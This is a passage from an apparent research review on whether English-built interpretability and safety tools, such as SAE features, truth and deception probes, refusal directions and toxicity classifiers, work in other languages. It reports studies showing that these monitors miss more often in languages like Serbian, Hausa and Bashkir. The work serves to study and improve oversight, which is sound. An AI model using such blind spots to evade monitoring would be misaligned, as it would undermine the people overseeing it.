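where wᵢ is the difference in feature i's average strength and α sets how hard to steer. The sum Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ equals the difference between the two sets' mean activations minus the difference between their mean errors. To do well, a dictionary only has to capture how languages differ on average. It could lose everything that distinguishes a lie from a true statement in Thai and still steer the model into Thai perfectly.

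The test also covered Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. With Llama Scope, under 3% of translations were in the intended language at every layer tested. Al Ghussin and colleagues attribute this to both English-heavy training data and design choices. The data can't be the main reason, since their own English-only SAEs reached about 60%.

### Their rule for choosing layers

Al Ghussin and colleagues also propose a way to choose the steering layer before training any SAE. At each layer, they take each language's mean activation minus the mean of all the other languages, and compute the correlation between every pair of the resulting vectors. They then calculate

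f = largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix / sum of all its eigenvalues

The quantity f is the share of the variation that lies along a single direction. They call f "multilinguality" and 1 − f "separability", and pick layers where f crosses 0.5, the point at which the two are equal. On the models' own activations, this rule selects layer 15 in Llama and layers 14 and 23 in Gemma.

Of the five layers they tested in each model, layer 15 in Llama and layer 14 in Gemma did give the best translation quality with their own SAEs. But the rule doesn't rank the layers it selects. In Gemma, steering at layer 23 produced the intended language less than half as often as steering at layer 14.

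The explanation for the rule is less convincing than the rule's results. Al Ghussin and colleagues interpret a high f as a sign that the languages share structure. But each vector is one language's mean minus the mean of the rest, so the vectors cancel out in a weighted sum and can't all point the same way. With only two languages, the vectors would be exact opposites, and f would be 1 however little the languages had in common. A high f more plausibly means the languages differ mainly along one axis.

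### Grammatical features that several languages use

The earlier finding that languages share many features for grammar comes from comparing individual features across languages. For each language and grammatical property, Brinkmann and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to a probe's output and kept the 32 most influential. They measured the overlap between two languages as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so an overlap of 50% means that the lists share about 21 of their 32 features.

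They then tested whether the probes depended on the shared features by removing them. Removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages reduced the average performance of Llama-3-8B's probes to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%. The probes therefore rely mostly on a fairly small set of features in all the languages.

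These features also affect what the model writes. While Llama-3-8B translated between English, French, German and Turkish, Brinkmann and colleagues set one feature, such as the one for plural nouns, to a multiple of its highest recorded strength. This often changed the number, tense or gender of the translation, and rarely changed its other properties. For some properties one feature wasn't enough, and some interventions produced nonsense. The best strength varied by language, so a setting tuned in English may not work in Turkish.

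This is good evidence that some features respond to the same grammatical property in many languages, though Aya-23's developers chose to support all 23 languages in the study. The result doesn't show how reliably a feature responds, because a feature could be among the 32 most influential for Turkish plurals and still fail to fire on a third of them.

### Toxic text in five languages

Detecting toxicity is closer to a safety monitor's task. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, built a toxicity detector from public SAEs for Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version. They added up each feature's strength over all the tokens in a text, recorded a 1 if the total was above 1 and a 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on these binary values.

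Classifiers trained and tested in the same language did best, with F1 scores above 0.99 in some English tests. On Spanish, Russian and German, English-trained classifiers had F1 scores 15 to 20% lower than classifiers trained in those languages. (The paper's description of the data lists French instead of German, so the fifth language is uncertain.) Translating the texts into English first didn't beat training in the original language. The gap stayed about the same whether the classifiers had a tenth of the training data or all of it, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain it.

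Gallifant and colleagues transfer a trained classifier between languages, including its weights and threshold, though they describe this as a test of how well features transfer. Some features may not fire on Russian insults. Others may fire but need a different weight, because Russian insults differ from English ones. The threshold may also be wrong. If the tokenizer splits Russian words into more pieces than English ones, each feature has more chances to fire in a Russian text, which could raise or lower all the scores. A native classifier corrects for all of these problems at once, so its advantage doesn't show how much of the loss comes from features that fail to fire.

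Gallifant and colleagues also trained classifiers on only the 10, 20 or 50 features whose average strength differed most between toxic and non-toxic texts. The paper is inconsistent about how these compare with classifiers that use every feature. It ranks them lower, but also reports that their average F1 was higher and varied less. If the second statement is right, part of the loss may come from the full classifiers learning to rely on features that are useful only in the training language.

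### The same sentence in English, Russian and Serbian

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested single features on translated sentences and checked whether they behaved as their labels would lead a reader to expect. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a fixed mapping converts one script into the other without loss. Two versions of a Serbian sentence can therefore differ only in script.

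Karne took 300 sentences of news, travel and instructional writing from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations. Each sentence was available in English, Russian and Serbian Cyrillic, and software converted the Serbian into Latin script. Claude Opus 4.6 then paraphrased every English sentence and translated the paraphrase into Russian and Serbian. Native speakers checked the results and corrected 4% of the English paraphrases, 9% of the Russian and 29% of the Serbian. Karne also paired each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length in the same language and script.

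The model was Gemma-3-27B, with public SAEs of 16,384 features for each layer. Karne recorded which features fired at the last token of each text, and measured overlap in the same way as Brinkmann and colleagues, as features active in both texts divided by features active in either. The averages over all 62 layers were:

| Texts compared | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic | Script | 0.73 |
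| English original and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | Language | 0.50 |
| English original and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English original and unrelated Russian sentence | Script, language, wording and meaning | 0.13 |

At layer 31, about 22 features fired on each text. If two texts have 22 active features each, an overlap of 0.39 means they share about 12, and an overlap of 0.13 means they share about 5. Having the same meaning therefore adds about 7 shared features. The overlap between English originals and Russian paraphrases was highest in the lower-middle layers, at 0.57, which would be about 16 of 22.

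The pattern was similar in Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope, the same SAEs that gave Al Ghussin and colleagues almost no control over the output language. A dictionary can evidently contain features that respond to the same meaning in several languages even if it is of little use for steering between them.

### Working out a miss rate

The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE features. It had labels for four of the model's layers, and Karne's main results use the ones Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote.

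For each sentence, Karne kept the features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. Another Claude model then read the labels and discarded features whose labels described something other than content, such as formatting or a particular language. It discarded a third of the labels overall and 45% at layer 53. Each remaining combination of a feature and a sentence was one test case. If the feature then didn't fire on another version of the same sentence, that counted as a miss:

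miss rate = cases in which the feature doesn't fire on that version / all cases

At layer 53, the miss rate across 1,392 cases was 25.6% in Serbian Latin and 34.6% in Serbian Cyrillic, compared with 7.3% on the English paraphrases. These percentages correspond to about 357, 482 and 102 misses. The Serbian rates average 30.1%, and the Cyrillic rate is 1.35 times the Latin rate.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic/Latin ratio |
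|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

In one miss, a layer-40 feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. Some misses occur in Serbian Latin instead. A feature labelled "diseases and conditions" fired on a sentence about infectious diseases in every version except Serbian Latin.

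Most features worked in Serbian. At layer 53 they fired on 65.4% of the Cyrillic translations, compared with 3.7% of unrelated Cyrillic sentences. At layer 16 they fired on 22% of the unrelated sentences, so many of the features there respond to something much more general than the sentence's meaning. Such features rarely miss, which may partly explain why Serbian miss rates are lower in the early layers.

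The Serbian miss rate was lower in larger models. Karne repeated the test on two smaller Gemma-3 models, using a second set of labels written by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. With these labels, the average Serbian miss rate in the latest layer tested was 53.8% in the 1-billion-parameter model, 32.6% in the 12-billion-parameter model and 26.3% in the 27-billion-parameter model. The English rate was between 6% and 10% in all three. Karne didn't measure miss rates outside the Gemma family.

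### How the choice of features widens the gap

The Serbian miss rate is four times the English one, but this overstates how much worse the features work in Serbian. Karne tested only features that had fired on the English original, and an English paraphrase is very similar to that original. This selection therefore lowers the miss rate much more for English than for Serbian.

Suppose a feature fires on 70% of relevant sentences in every language, independently across languages, and rewording a sentence within a language never changes whether it fires. If we keep only the sentences on which it fired in both English and Russian, it will miss none of the English paraphrases or Russian originals but 30% of the Serbian versions, even though it is equally reliable in all three languages. If we had selected on English and Serbian instead, the 30% miss rate would have appeared in Russian.

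Karne acknowledges this and treats the gap between languages as an upper bound. Repeating the test with Serbian among the languages used for selection and Russian held out would show how much of the gap is due to selection.

Selection favours Russian as well as English, yet the features missed 15.4% of Russian originals at layer 53, about twice the English rate. This is better evidence that the features are less reliable outside English, although the two Russian versions may differ more in wording than the two English ones, since one is a professional translation and the other a machine translation of a paraphrase. The Serbian miss rate is about four times the English rate but only about twice the Russian rate.

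### Reading only the last token

A feature for athletes might fire on the word for "skier" but no longer be active by the end of the sentence. Karne would count that as a miss, but a monitor that checked every token would catch it. The problem could be worse in Serbian because the tokenizer splits its words into more pieces. The English originals average 26 tokens, the Russian translations 36, the Serbian Latin translations 40 and the Serbian Cyrillic translations 45. Miss rates rise in the same order at every layer.

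Karne checked whether token counts explain the difference between the two Serbian scripts. Sentences that gained more tokens in Cyrillic had slightly less overlap between their Latin and Cyrillic features, but token counts accounted for only about 3% of the variation, so they are unlikely to be the main cause. But the check used the overlap of all features, averaged over every layer, while the largest difference in misses is in content features at layer 53. A direct check would count a miss only if the feature did not fire anywhere in the sentence.

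### Whether another feature fires instead

When a feature doesn't fire in Serbian, the model may still represent the concept through another feature. A sentence about a president might activate a "political leaders" feature in English and a more general politics feature in Serbian. Karne raises this possibility but doesn't examine which features fired in place of the missing ones.

A researcher who picks one feature by its label and watches only that feature will miss the sentence either way. But a classifier trained on all the features in Serbian could learn to use the replacement, which may partly explain why native classifiers did better in the toxicity tests.

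A miss can also mean that the feature responded too weakly to count. In these SAEs, a feature's strength is set to zero when it falls below that feature's threshold. At layer 31, the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, so it would have to weaken by about 40% to disappear. If many Serbian misses fall just below the threshold, lowering the thresholds for Serbian could recover them, much as moving a probe's threshold does. Karne recorded only whether each feature fired, so the miss rates don't show whether a response was slightly too weak or absent.

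### Latin and Cyrillic

The comparison between the two scripts is the strongest part of the study. Karne used neither Serbian version to select features, so selection can't explain the difference in the same way. If anything, choosing features that fire in Russian might favour Serbian Cyrillic, since many words look similar in the two languages, but Cyrillic still had more misses.

The ratio at layer 16 is indistinguishable from 1, but by layer 53 its 95% interval runs from 1.23 to 1.48. With the Gemini labels, the ratio was 1.36. The difference also appears in every group of topics. Pooled over the four layers, the ratio ranges from 1.14 for science and technology to 1.23 for history and geography. Karne tentatively attributes the difference to the model having seen less Serbian in Cyrillic than in Latin during training.

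Script has a small effect on the features as a whole. Changing the script of a Serbian sentence altered fewer of its active features than paraphrasing an English sentence did. Karne contrasts this with earlier work in which other languages activated largely different features when written in Latin letters instead of their usual script. Such romanised text is rare, so its unfamiliarity may have changed the features as much as the script did, whereas both Serbian scripts are in normal use.

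### When the English label was already wrong

So far, these results are mostly about the features, not their labels. Karne used the labels only to decide which features to test, and skipping that step gave similar script ratios at every layer. A miss shows that a feature responded differently to two versions of a sentence. It is a failure of the label only if the sentence contains what the label describes.

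Karne checked this by hand for 60 of the misses. In 92% of cases, the label at least partly described the texts on which the feature fired most. But the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58% of cases, and clearly present in 42%. In one published example, the label is "emergency preparedness" and the sentence is about negotiators and prisoners' demands. In another, the label is "news and politics" and the sentence is about suspected bird flu.

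In the other 42% of cases, the label implied that the feature should not fire in any language. The feature therefore behaved as labelled in Serbian, but not in English and Russian, where it fired. These cases show that the labels are incomplete, but not that they are accurate in English and fail in Serbian.

Multiplying the 30.1% miss rate by 58% wouldn't correct for this, because we would also need to know how often the concept was present when the feature fired, and Karne checked only misses. The sample is also small, and Karne was the only annotator and could see the layer and script of each case.

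A label can also be wrong because the feature fires on extra things in the new language. The "Olympic athletes" feature, for example, might also fire on an unrelated Serbian expression. Features rarely fired on the unrelated Serbian sentences at layer 53, which makes this less of a concern. But those sentences were chosen only for their length and language, so they wouldn't reveal a feature that fires on one particular Serbian topic unless that topic came up.

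### Labels written from several languages

Karne suggests giving the labelling model examples from several languages, or flagging features that respond inconsistently to translations of the same text. Examples in several languages would cover Serbian and could also improve the English label. If a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fires on Russian sentences about hostages and strikes, a labelling model given those sentences might produce a broader label, such as "crises and how people respond to them".

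The examples would have to be the strongest ones within each language, because if a feature fires more strongly in English, the strongest examples from a mixed collection will still be mostly English. The labelling model also needs examples on which the feature did not fire, because a list of Serbian sentences on which it did fire doesn't show that it misses a third of the relevant ones.

That information may be easier to give as numbers than as a description. A directory could run each feature on translated sentences and show its miss rate in every language beside the label. For the average content feature at layer 53, the miss rates would be 7% for English paraphrases, 15% for Russian, 26% for Serbian Latin and 35% for Serbian Cyrillic. The directory should choose test sentences by whether they contain the concept, not by whether the feature fired in English, because the selection problem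 would apply here too.

If a feature responds to deception only in English, an accurate label would help people avoid using it in Serbian, but they would still need another feature or a native probe, because a better label would not make the feature fire more often. Training the dictionary on more languages might reduce these misses. Anyone could test this directly by measuring miss rates in both sets of matched SAEs from Al Ghussin and colleagues.

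Karne leaves both labelling proposals to future work, and none of the other three studies tests them. A simple experiment would write two labels for each feature, one from English examples and one from examples in several languages. Another model would then use each label to predict which new Serbian sentences activate the feature. If the multilingual labels gave better predictions in Serbian without doing worse in English, they would be worth the extra effort. The Serbian sentences should include some that mention the concept and some that don't, because otherwise a label that predicted activation on every sentence would look perfect.

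## Training data share or distance between languages

English-derived tools often do worst in languages such as Amharic, Hausa and Bashkir, and there are two main explanations. The first is that the language's share of the training data was too small for the model to represent it well, or to represent it the same way as English. The second is that the language's structure is so distant from that of English that the model encodes the same property along a different direction, however much text it was trained on. Developers can address the first problem by adding training text in the language, but the second needs a different fix.

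### Why the two are hard to separate

German, French and Spanish are structurally close to English and have plenty of text on the web, while Amharic and Hausa are distant and have little, so the effects of distance and training data are hard to separate. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025) ran into this problem when it tested how well models handled word meanings in languages they had not been fine-tuned on. Accuracy in a language rose strongly with the amount of pretraining text in it. Accuracy had a weaker and less consistent link with syntactic similarity, which was itself highly correlated with the amount of text.

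A regression can include both predictors, but their correlation r multiplies the standard error of each estimated effect by

1 / √(1 − r²)

If training data share and language distance are correlated at r = 0.9, the standard error of each one's estimated effect is about 2.3 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. A study would then need roughly five times as many languages to get the same precision. Most studies have fewer than twenty.

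A correlation with syntactic distance doesn't show that syntax is the cause, because languages that are close in syntax are often close in other ways too. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, found that languages with similar syntax also tend to share more tokens and more words of common origin. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (2026) reports that hundreds of typological features carry one coarse signal, and that any one of them recovers most of it.

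Scarce text in a language could lower the native probe's score, leaving only a small transfer gap, or it could produce a representation that only the native probe finds, making the gap large. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* measures accuracy in the target language, which doesn't distinguish these two cases.

### Agreement probes in seventeen languages

Rahbar tested the effect of distance between languages in XGLM-1.7B, a small multilingual model from a family released in 2021. Rahbar trained probes to detect errors in subject–verb agreement, such as "the dogs barks", from the middle-layer activation at the verb. The seventeen languages included German, Catalan, Finnish, Basque, Turkish, Hindi and Arabic. Each probe was trained on 180 sentence pairs in one language (163 for Basque) and tested on the other sixteen, which gives 272 ordered language pairs.

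The distances between languages came from URIEL, which describes each language by a list of syntactic features. English is 0.10 from German and 0.49 from Turkish. Transferred probes were less accurate at greater distances, with a correlation of −0.66 between distance and accuracy.

However, the native probes also got worse with distance. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and although the probes averaged 72.9%, they scored only 49.7% in Arabic, 49.3% in Turkish, 43.3% in Urdu and 37.5% in Hindi. A language's native accuracy correlated at −0.74 with its average distance from the other languages. If a Turkish probe doesn't work even in Turkish, its failure in Spanish is not evidence that the distance between the two languages hinders transfer.

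Without these four languages, 156 pairs remain and the correlation weakens to −0.47. Distance then accounts for 22% of the variation in transfer, down from 43%. Rahbar resampled the thirteen remaining languages to see how much the result depended on which ones were included, and the 95% interval ran from −0.77 to +0.18. A permutation test still gave p = 0.025, so distance and transfer are probably related among these thirteen languages, but the strength of the relationship is very uncertain.

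Dropping the four languages with failed probes narrows the range of distances, which could explain the whole drop in the correlation, so the drop doesn't show that the failed probes created half of the relationship. The four are among the five most distant languages, and removing the extremes of a range weakens a correlation even if the underlying relationship is unchanged. Of the 2,380 ways to drop four languages, only three others narrow the range as much, and they give correlations of −0.46, −0.33 and −0.48. Rahbar concludes that this sample can't separate the effect of distance from the unreliability of the probes.

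Rahbar also measured transfer accuracy, not the transfer gap. The raw results are public, so someone could repeat the analysis using the transfer gap instead, and only for the thirteen languages where the probes work.

### Why four native probes failed

Rahbar rules out differences in the number of probe examples but leaves three explanations open: the languages' shares of the model's training text, the way the tokenizer splits their words, and a different encoding of agreement. Hindi may be a separate case because its accuracy is significantly below chance, which suggests inverted labels or a probe that reads the wrong token. Removing Hindi hardly changes the correlations.

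Training share alone doesn't explain the failures well. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021), which introduced XGLM, puts Turkish and Arabic in the same medium-resource group as Greek and Bulgarian, whose probes worked. It classes Hindi and Urdu as low-resource, but the 7.5-billion-parameter XGLM was about as accurate on entailment questions in Hindi (49.4%) as in German (49.2%). Guessing would give 33% in either language. The smaller model that Rahbar used may be weaker in Hindi.

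Basque's native probe reached 75.5%, although both distance and training data share would suggest a poor result. Basque is the second most distant of the seventeen languages, and with at most about a million speakers, it probably had less training text than Turkish or Arabic. It also had the fewest probe examples.

### Pairs or languages as the unit

Rahbar also added each probe's direction to the activations while the model processed sentences in other languages, and measured the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. Compared with random directions of the same size, a language's own direction raised this margin by 6.21 nats on average, and directions from other languages raised it by 2.85, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 17. Directions from other languages raised the margin more than random ones in 223 of the 272 pairs,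 so steering worked across languages.

Even the directions from the four languages whose probes failed beat random directions on average. Those probes may have picked up something about agreement, or random directions may be too easy to beat. Rahbar notes that the random directions matched the real ones in size but not in how they lie relative to the model's activations, and that directions from probes trained on shuffled labels would be a stricter control.

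The advantage over random directions seemed to shrink as the distance between languages grew, with a correlation of −0.22. The p-value is 0.0006 if the 272 language pairs are treated as independent observations, but 0.155 if the seventeen languages are the units.

The 272 pairs are not independent, because each language appears in 32 of them. If the tokenizer split Turkish verbs badly, for example, and this made Turkish hard to steer and its own direction noisy, all 32 results involving Turkish would get worse together. Because Turkish is also the most distant language in the sample, this one problem would look like 32 separate confirmations that distance weakens steering. Any correlation stronger than about 0.12 would be significant at the 5% level if the 272 pairs were independent.

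To count languages instead, Rahbar kept the steering results fixed and shuffled the language names in the table of distances, so that all the distances for a given language, such as Turkish, moved together. The p-value is the share of 10,000 such shuffles that give a correlation at least as strong as the real one. The fall in probe transfer is significant under this test (p = 0.0001). The steering trend is not, though its correlation of −0.22 is compatible with a modest effect that seventeen languages are too few to confirm.

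Boguraev and colleagues did find that interventions work less well between more distant languages. They studied number agreement, the gender of pronouns and questions such as "I know what she saw" in fifteen languages and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. For each construction, they learned a direction a, of length one, and used it to replace part of one activation, b, with the corresponding part of another, s:

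b ← b + ((s − b)·a) a

If b comes from "the man" and s from "the men", and a captures grammatical number, the model should switch from "is" to "are". Directions learned in one language also worked in others, including languages with different scripts, but for all three constructions the effect was weaker between more distant languages. Their analysis accounted for some languages being better or worse sources or targets in general, which deals with much of the Turkish problem. They also trained the directions to change the model's output, whereas Rahbar took them from probes, so their measurements may be less noisy than Rahbar's.

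For one of the models, mGPT, Boguraev and colleagues could also compare transfer with the amount of training data. Across three constructions, a language's overall transfer correlated with its typical closeness to the other languages at 0.59, 0.85 and 0.75, and with its number of training documents at 0.23, 0.72 and 0.20. This favours distance, but only weakly, because the correlations cover 7 to 13 languages. With 13 languages, a measured correlation of 0.23 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.37 to 0.69.

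All of these models are small, and XGLM is five years old. Rahbar also tested only one layer and one grammatical property, so probes at another layer might work in the four languages where these failed. Boguraev and colleagues found that, for agreement, distance mattered slightly more in the larger models, but we can infer little about frontier models from a range of 1 to 3.4 billion parameters.

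### Similarity to English inside the model

A small share of training data and a large distance from English could each cause these failures by making a language's activations less similar to English ones. In *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*, Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025) learned vectors that move activations in a given language towards those for the same text in English. Adding such a vector raised average accuracy on maths problems from 32.6% to 38.6% in Aya-23-8B and from 19.6% to 22.9% in Llama-2-7B.

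They then applied vectors learned for one language to another. This worked better the more similarly the model represented the two languages. But they tested only six pairs, such as Spanish to German and Japanese to Chinese, which they had chosen for their similarity. The result also fits both explanations, since scarce training text and unfamiliar structure could each make representations diverge.

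Mahmoud and colleagues attribute similarity to English mainly to the amount of training text. Their comparison of French, German, Italian and Spanish with Thai, Bengali and Telugu can't establish this, because the two groups also differ in their distance from English. Comparing models gives better evidence, because the distance between languages is the same for every model and so can't explain differences between models. Some low-resource languages were more similar to English in Aya-23, which was trained for multilingual use, while most languages were very different from English in Qwen1.5, which was trained on a great deal of Chinese text.

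They also report that vectors from languages less similar to English do more harm to performance on English prompts, especially in Llama-2. Their figures don't fit this claim well. The Bengali vector lowered Llama-2's accuracy in English from 32.0% to 30.8%, while the German vector lowered it to 26.8% and the French one to 26.4%.

Both explanations are about whole languages, so they cannot account for a model failing on one Italian question and not on another. *Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared questions that a model answered correctly in both English and another language with those it answered correctly only in English. It counted a non-English question as aligned if its activation was closer to that of its English translation than to those of non-matching texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the questions answered correctly in both languages were more often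 aligned in 30 of 33 combinations of language, benchmark and alignment measure, although the difference was significant in only 8.

To test whether misalignment between languages causes the failures, the researchers copied the activation from the English version of a question into the model while it processed the version in the other language. At layer 14, this corrected 68.9% of the answers to 148 Italian reading questions that the model had got wrong. Some of these corrections could come from copying the answer letter itself, so the researchers also copied activations from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. For 41.2% of the questions, only the activation from the matching English question produced the right answer.

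The Italian activations therefore lacked something that the English ones contained and that the later layers could use. This explains how transfer fails in these cases, but not why the Italian activations lack it. Ravisankar and colleagues found more alignment in languages that are close to English and rich in data than in Hindi and Thai, but did not try to separate the effects of closeness and data. They tested the model's answers rather than probes, so their results don't show whether an English truth probe fails on the same inputs. If it does, a monitor could use alignment to flag unreliable readings.

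### Comparisons that could decide

Separating the two explanations requires cases where they predict different results. The table lists their predictions for a tool built in English.

| Comparison | If data share is the cause | If distance is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| One language in two scripts, one with less text | Larger loss in the script with less text | Equal losses |
| A close relative of English with little text, such as Faroese | Large loss | Small loss |
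| A distant language with much text, such as Japanese | Small loss | Large loss |
| The same language in two models with different training mixes | Loss depends on the mix | Similar loss in both |

Serbian is the best existing case of one language written in two scripts, and dictionary features missed more sentences in Cyrillic than in Latin script. Structural distance can't explain the difference, because the language is the same. But the amount of training text also changes with the script, so the comparison can't separate the effect of data share from that of the alphabet.

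Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner version of this test in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*. They duplicated the English vocabulary, giving every token a copy with a different ID, and trained small models on text in both versions. The two versions function as languages with identical grammar and no tokens in common, so any failure of transfer between them must come from something other than structure.

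Schäfer and colleagues' result contradicts the simplest form of the data-share explanation. When each copy had half of the text, the average cosine similarity between twin tokens was only 0.02. When one copy had 90% and the other 10%, it rose to 0.28. Compared with the equal split, models fine-tuned on tasks in the larger copy also did better on the same tasks in the smaller one, but the model predicted text in the smaller copy less well. Having less text in a language thus made the model worse at that language but brought the language's representations closer to those of the dominant one. For probes, this would mean a lower native score and perhaps a smaller transfer gap.

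The finding may not apply to languages such as Hausa. A 10% share is far larger than German's 0.17% share of Llama-2's training data. When Schäfer and colleagues later tested English and French, they could not establish that imbalance improved transfer.

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) held the amount of text constant. They compared models trained on one language each, with 1,000 MB of text per language after adjusting for how much information a megabyte carries. They then scored how similarly two models arranged the same translated sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 36 language pairs, similarity fell as syntactic distance increased (rank correlation −0.64), from 0.82 for English and German to 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic.

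This is the most direct evidence that distance matters when data share is held equal, although the significance test treats 36 pairs from nine languages as independent. The same study also supports the data-share explanation, since similarity rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 MB to 1,000 MB. With equal amounts of text, languages that usually have little training data did well. For English paired with Swahili or Tagalog, translated sentences scored 0.59 higher in similarity at the middle layer than mismatched ones, the same margin as for Chinese at the last layer. This suggests that much of Swahili's usual disadvantage comes from a lack of text. Amharic had a smaller margin, 0.41, because even mismatched sentences were fairly similar.

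*Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared training mixes using two models of the same size and architecture. Llama-2-7B's training text is mostly English, while about 55% of Baichuan2-7B's is Chinese. The researchers used the models' activations to predict brain activity in people listening to *The Little Prince*. The table gives prediction accuracy as a share of the highest achievable accuracy.

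| Model | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.85 |

The order of English and Chinese reverses with the training mix, so the dominant language matters a great deal. Distance between languages may also matter. In the first row, Llama-2 did much better in French than in Chinese, though each made up less than 0.2% of its training text. Guo and colleagues fitted their predictions separately in each language, so the scores resemble those of native probes and don't measure transfer. They are also only suggestive, because the study covered three languages, each recorded at a different site. But the design would suit probes well, since someone could train an English truth probe on each model and see whether the transfer gap in Chinese differs.

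There is less evidence on close relatives with little training text and distant languages with a lot of it. The English refusal direction worked better in Belarusian than in Bashkir, which fits an effect of distance if the relevant distance is to Russian. It may be distance to the nearest language with plenty of text that matters, rather than distance to English. In the entailment study, Japanese remained the outlier in a model trained on about as much Japanese text as Spanish. This also favours distance as the explanation, but Japanese differs from Spanish in script as well.

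These cases make it unlikely that either cause is enough by itself. A language's share of the training data seems to have more influence on how well a model represents the language, while its distance from English seems to have more influence on how closely that representation matches the English one. This division is a hypothesis, because none of the controlled comparisons measures the transfer gap for a safety-relevant probe or steering vector.

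### Script and safety training as further causes

Script could itself affect transfer, because languages with different alphabets share few tokens. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* found that language pairs with a common script transfer more on average. But script alone was hardly better than chance at predicting how much one language helps another. Predictions from typological features were also at least as accurate for pairs with different scripts as for pairs with the same one. Script is therefore probably not the main reason distance predicts transfer, but it still complicates comparisons of only a few languages, such as Spanish and Japanese.

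Refusal may also fail because the model lacks safety training in a language, as may be the case for Bashkir and Tajik. The model could then comply with harmful requests even if the language is close to English and has plenty of text.

Missing safety training should mainly affect tools for refusal and harm, while scarce text or unfamiliar structure should also affect tools for grammar and truth. A researcher could therefore help separate these causes by testing several English tools in the same model and language. If the truth and grammar probes have small transfer gaps in Bashkir but the refusal direction fails, missing safety training is the likely cause. If all three fail but versions built from Bashkir text work, the cause is more likely to be Bashkir's small share of the training data or its distance from English.

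## Machine-translated test data

Much of the evidence so far comes from English texts machine-translated into other languages. Wang et al. used Google Translate for PolyRefuse, while Xiao et al. and Alvi et al. used language models. The benchmarks in the grammaticality studies are the main exception.

Machine translation is an easy way to make test data in other languages, and the English labels can be reused. It also keeps the content the same in every language, so differences in topic can't explain differences in scores. But the scores depend on the translation as well as the model, and a translation can raise or lower them.

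### The origin of the concern

*Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) raised this problem for transfer between languages. It examined XNLI, a dataset of English sentence pairs that professional translators had put into 14 other languages. They translated the two sentences of each pair separately, so a word that appeared in both English sentences could be translated as two different words. Models tend to treat shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. XLM-R, trained on the English task, predicted "follows" for 32.4% of English pairs but 27.0% of pairs in the other languages. The correct share was a third in every language.

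When Artetxe and colleagues adjusted the constant for each answer so that the model predicted each answer in the correct proportion, average accuracy rose from 81.0% to 82.4%. At least part of the displacement they corrected came from how the translators worked, even though the correction looks just like repairing a language offset.

Artetxe and colleagues also had Spanish speakers write 2,490 new examples, then had them translated into English by professionals and by machine. XLM-R scored 81.0% on the Spanish originals, 77.5% on the professional translations and 78.5% on the machine translations. It did worse in English than in Spanish, even though its training examples were in English. Training it on English sentences that had been translated into Finnish and back raised its scores on the two translated sets, but not on the Spanish originals. They concluded that XNLI had overstated the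 transfer gap.

### When translation makes transfer look better

Translated text carries traces of its source language, which linguists call translationese. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) trained small models on English translated from 24 languages. These models predicted native English less well, and those whose source languages had similar structures were better at predicting each other's training text. Thai translated from English may likewise keep English sentence structure. If this brings a model's activations closer to those for English than ordinary Thai would, a probe trained on English will do better on the translated test data than in use.

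The closest evidence on activations comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*. They gave language models two versions of a text, one written by a person and one machine-translated into another language and back, and asked which was better. GPT-4o showed little bias towards the machine version in high-resource languages but much more in low-resource ones. They also measured how close each version's hidden states were to the average for English. The models chose the machine version more often when its hidden states were closer to that average than the human version's were.

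This doesn't establish that machine-translated text is closer to English on average, and Zhang and colleagues tested preferences, not probes. The human texts came from Belebele, a reading test whose non-English versions are professional translations from English, so the comparison is between two kinds of translated text.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* allows a more direct check because it reports the retained component for both literal and localised requests. The localised value was lower in 10 of the 12 model-language pairs, as you would expect if literal translations make transfer look better than it is. Both values use the same safe requests, so a mismatch between datasets can't explain the difference. But the largest drop was only 3.2 percentage points, for Hausa in Qwen2.5-7B, and the localised requests also began as translations from English.

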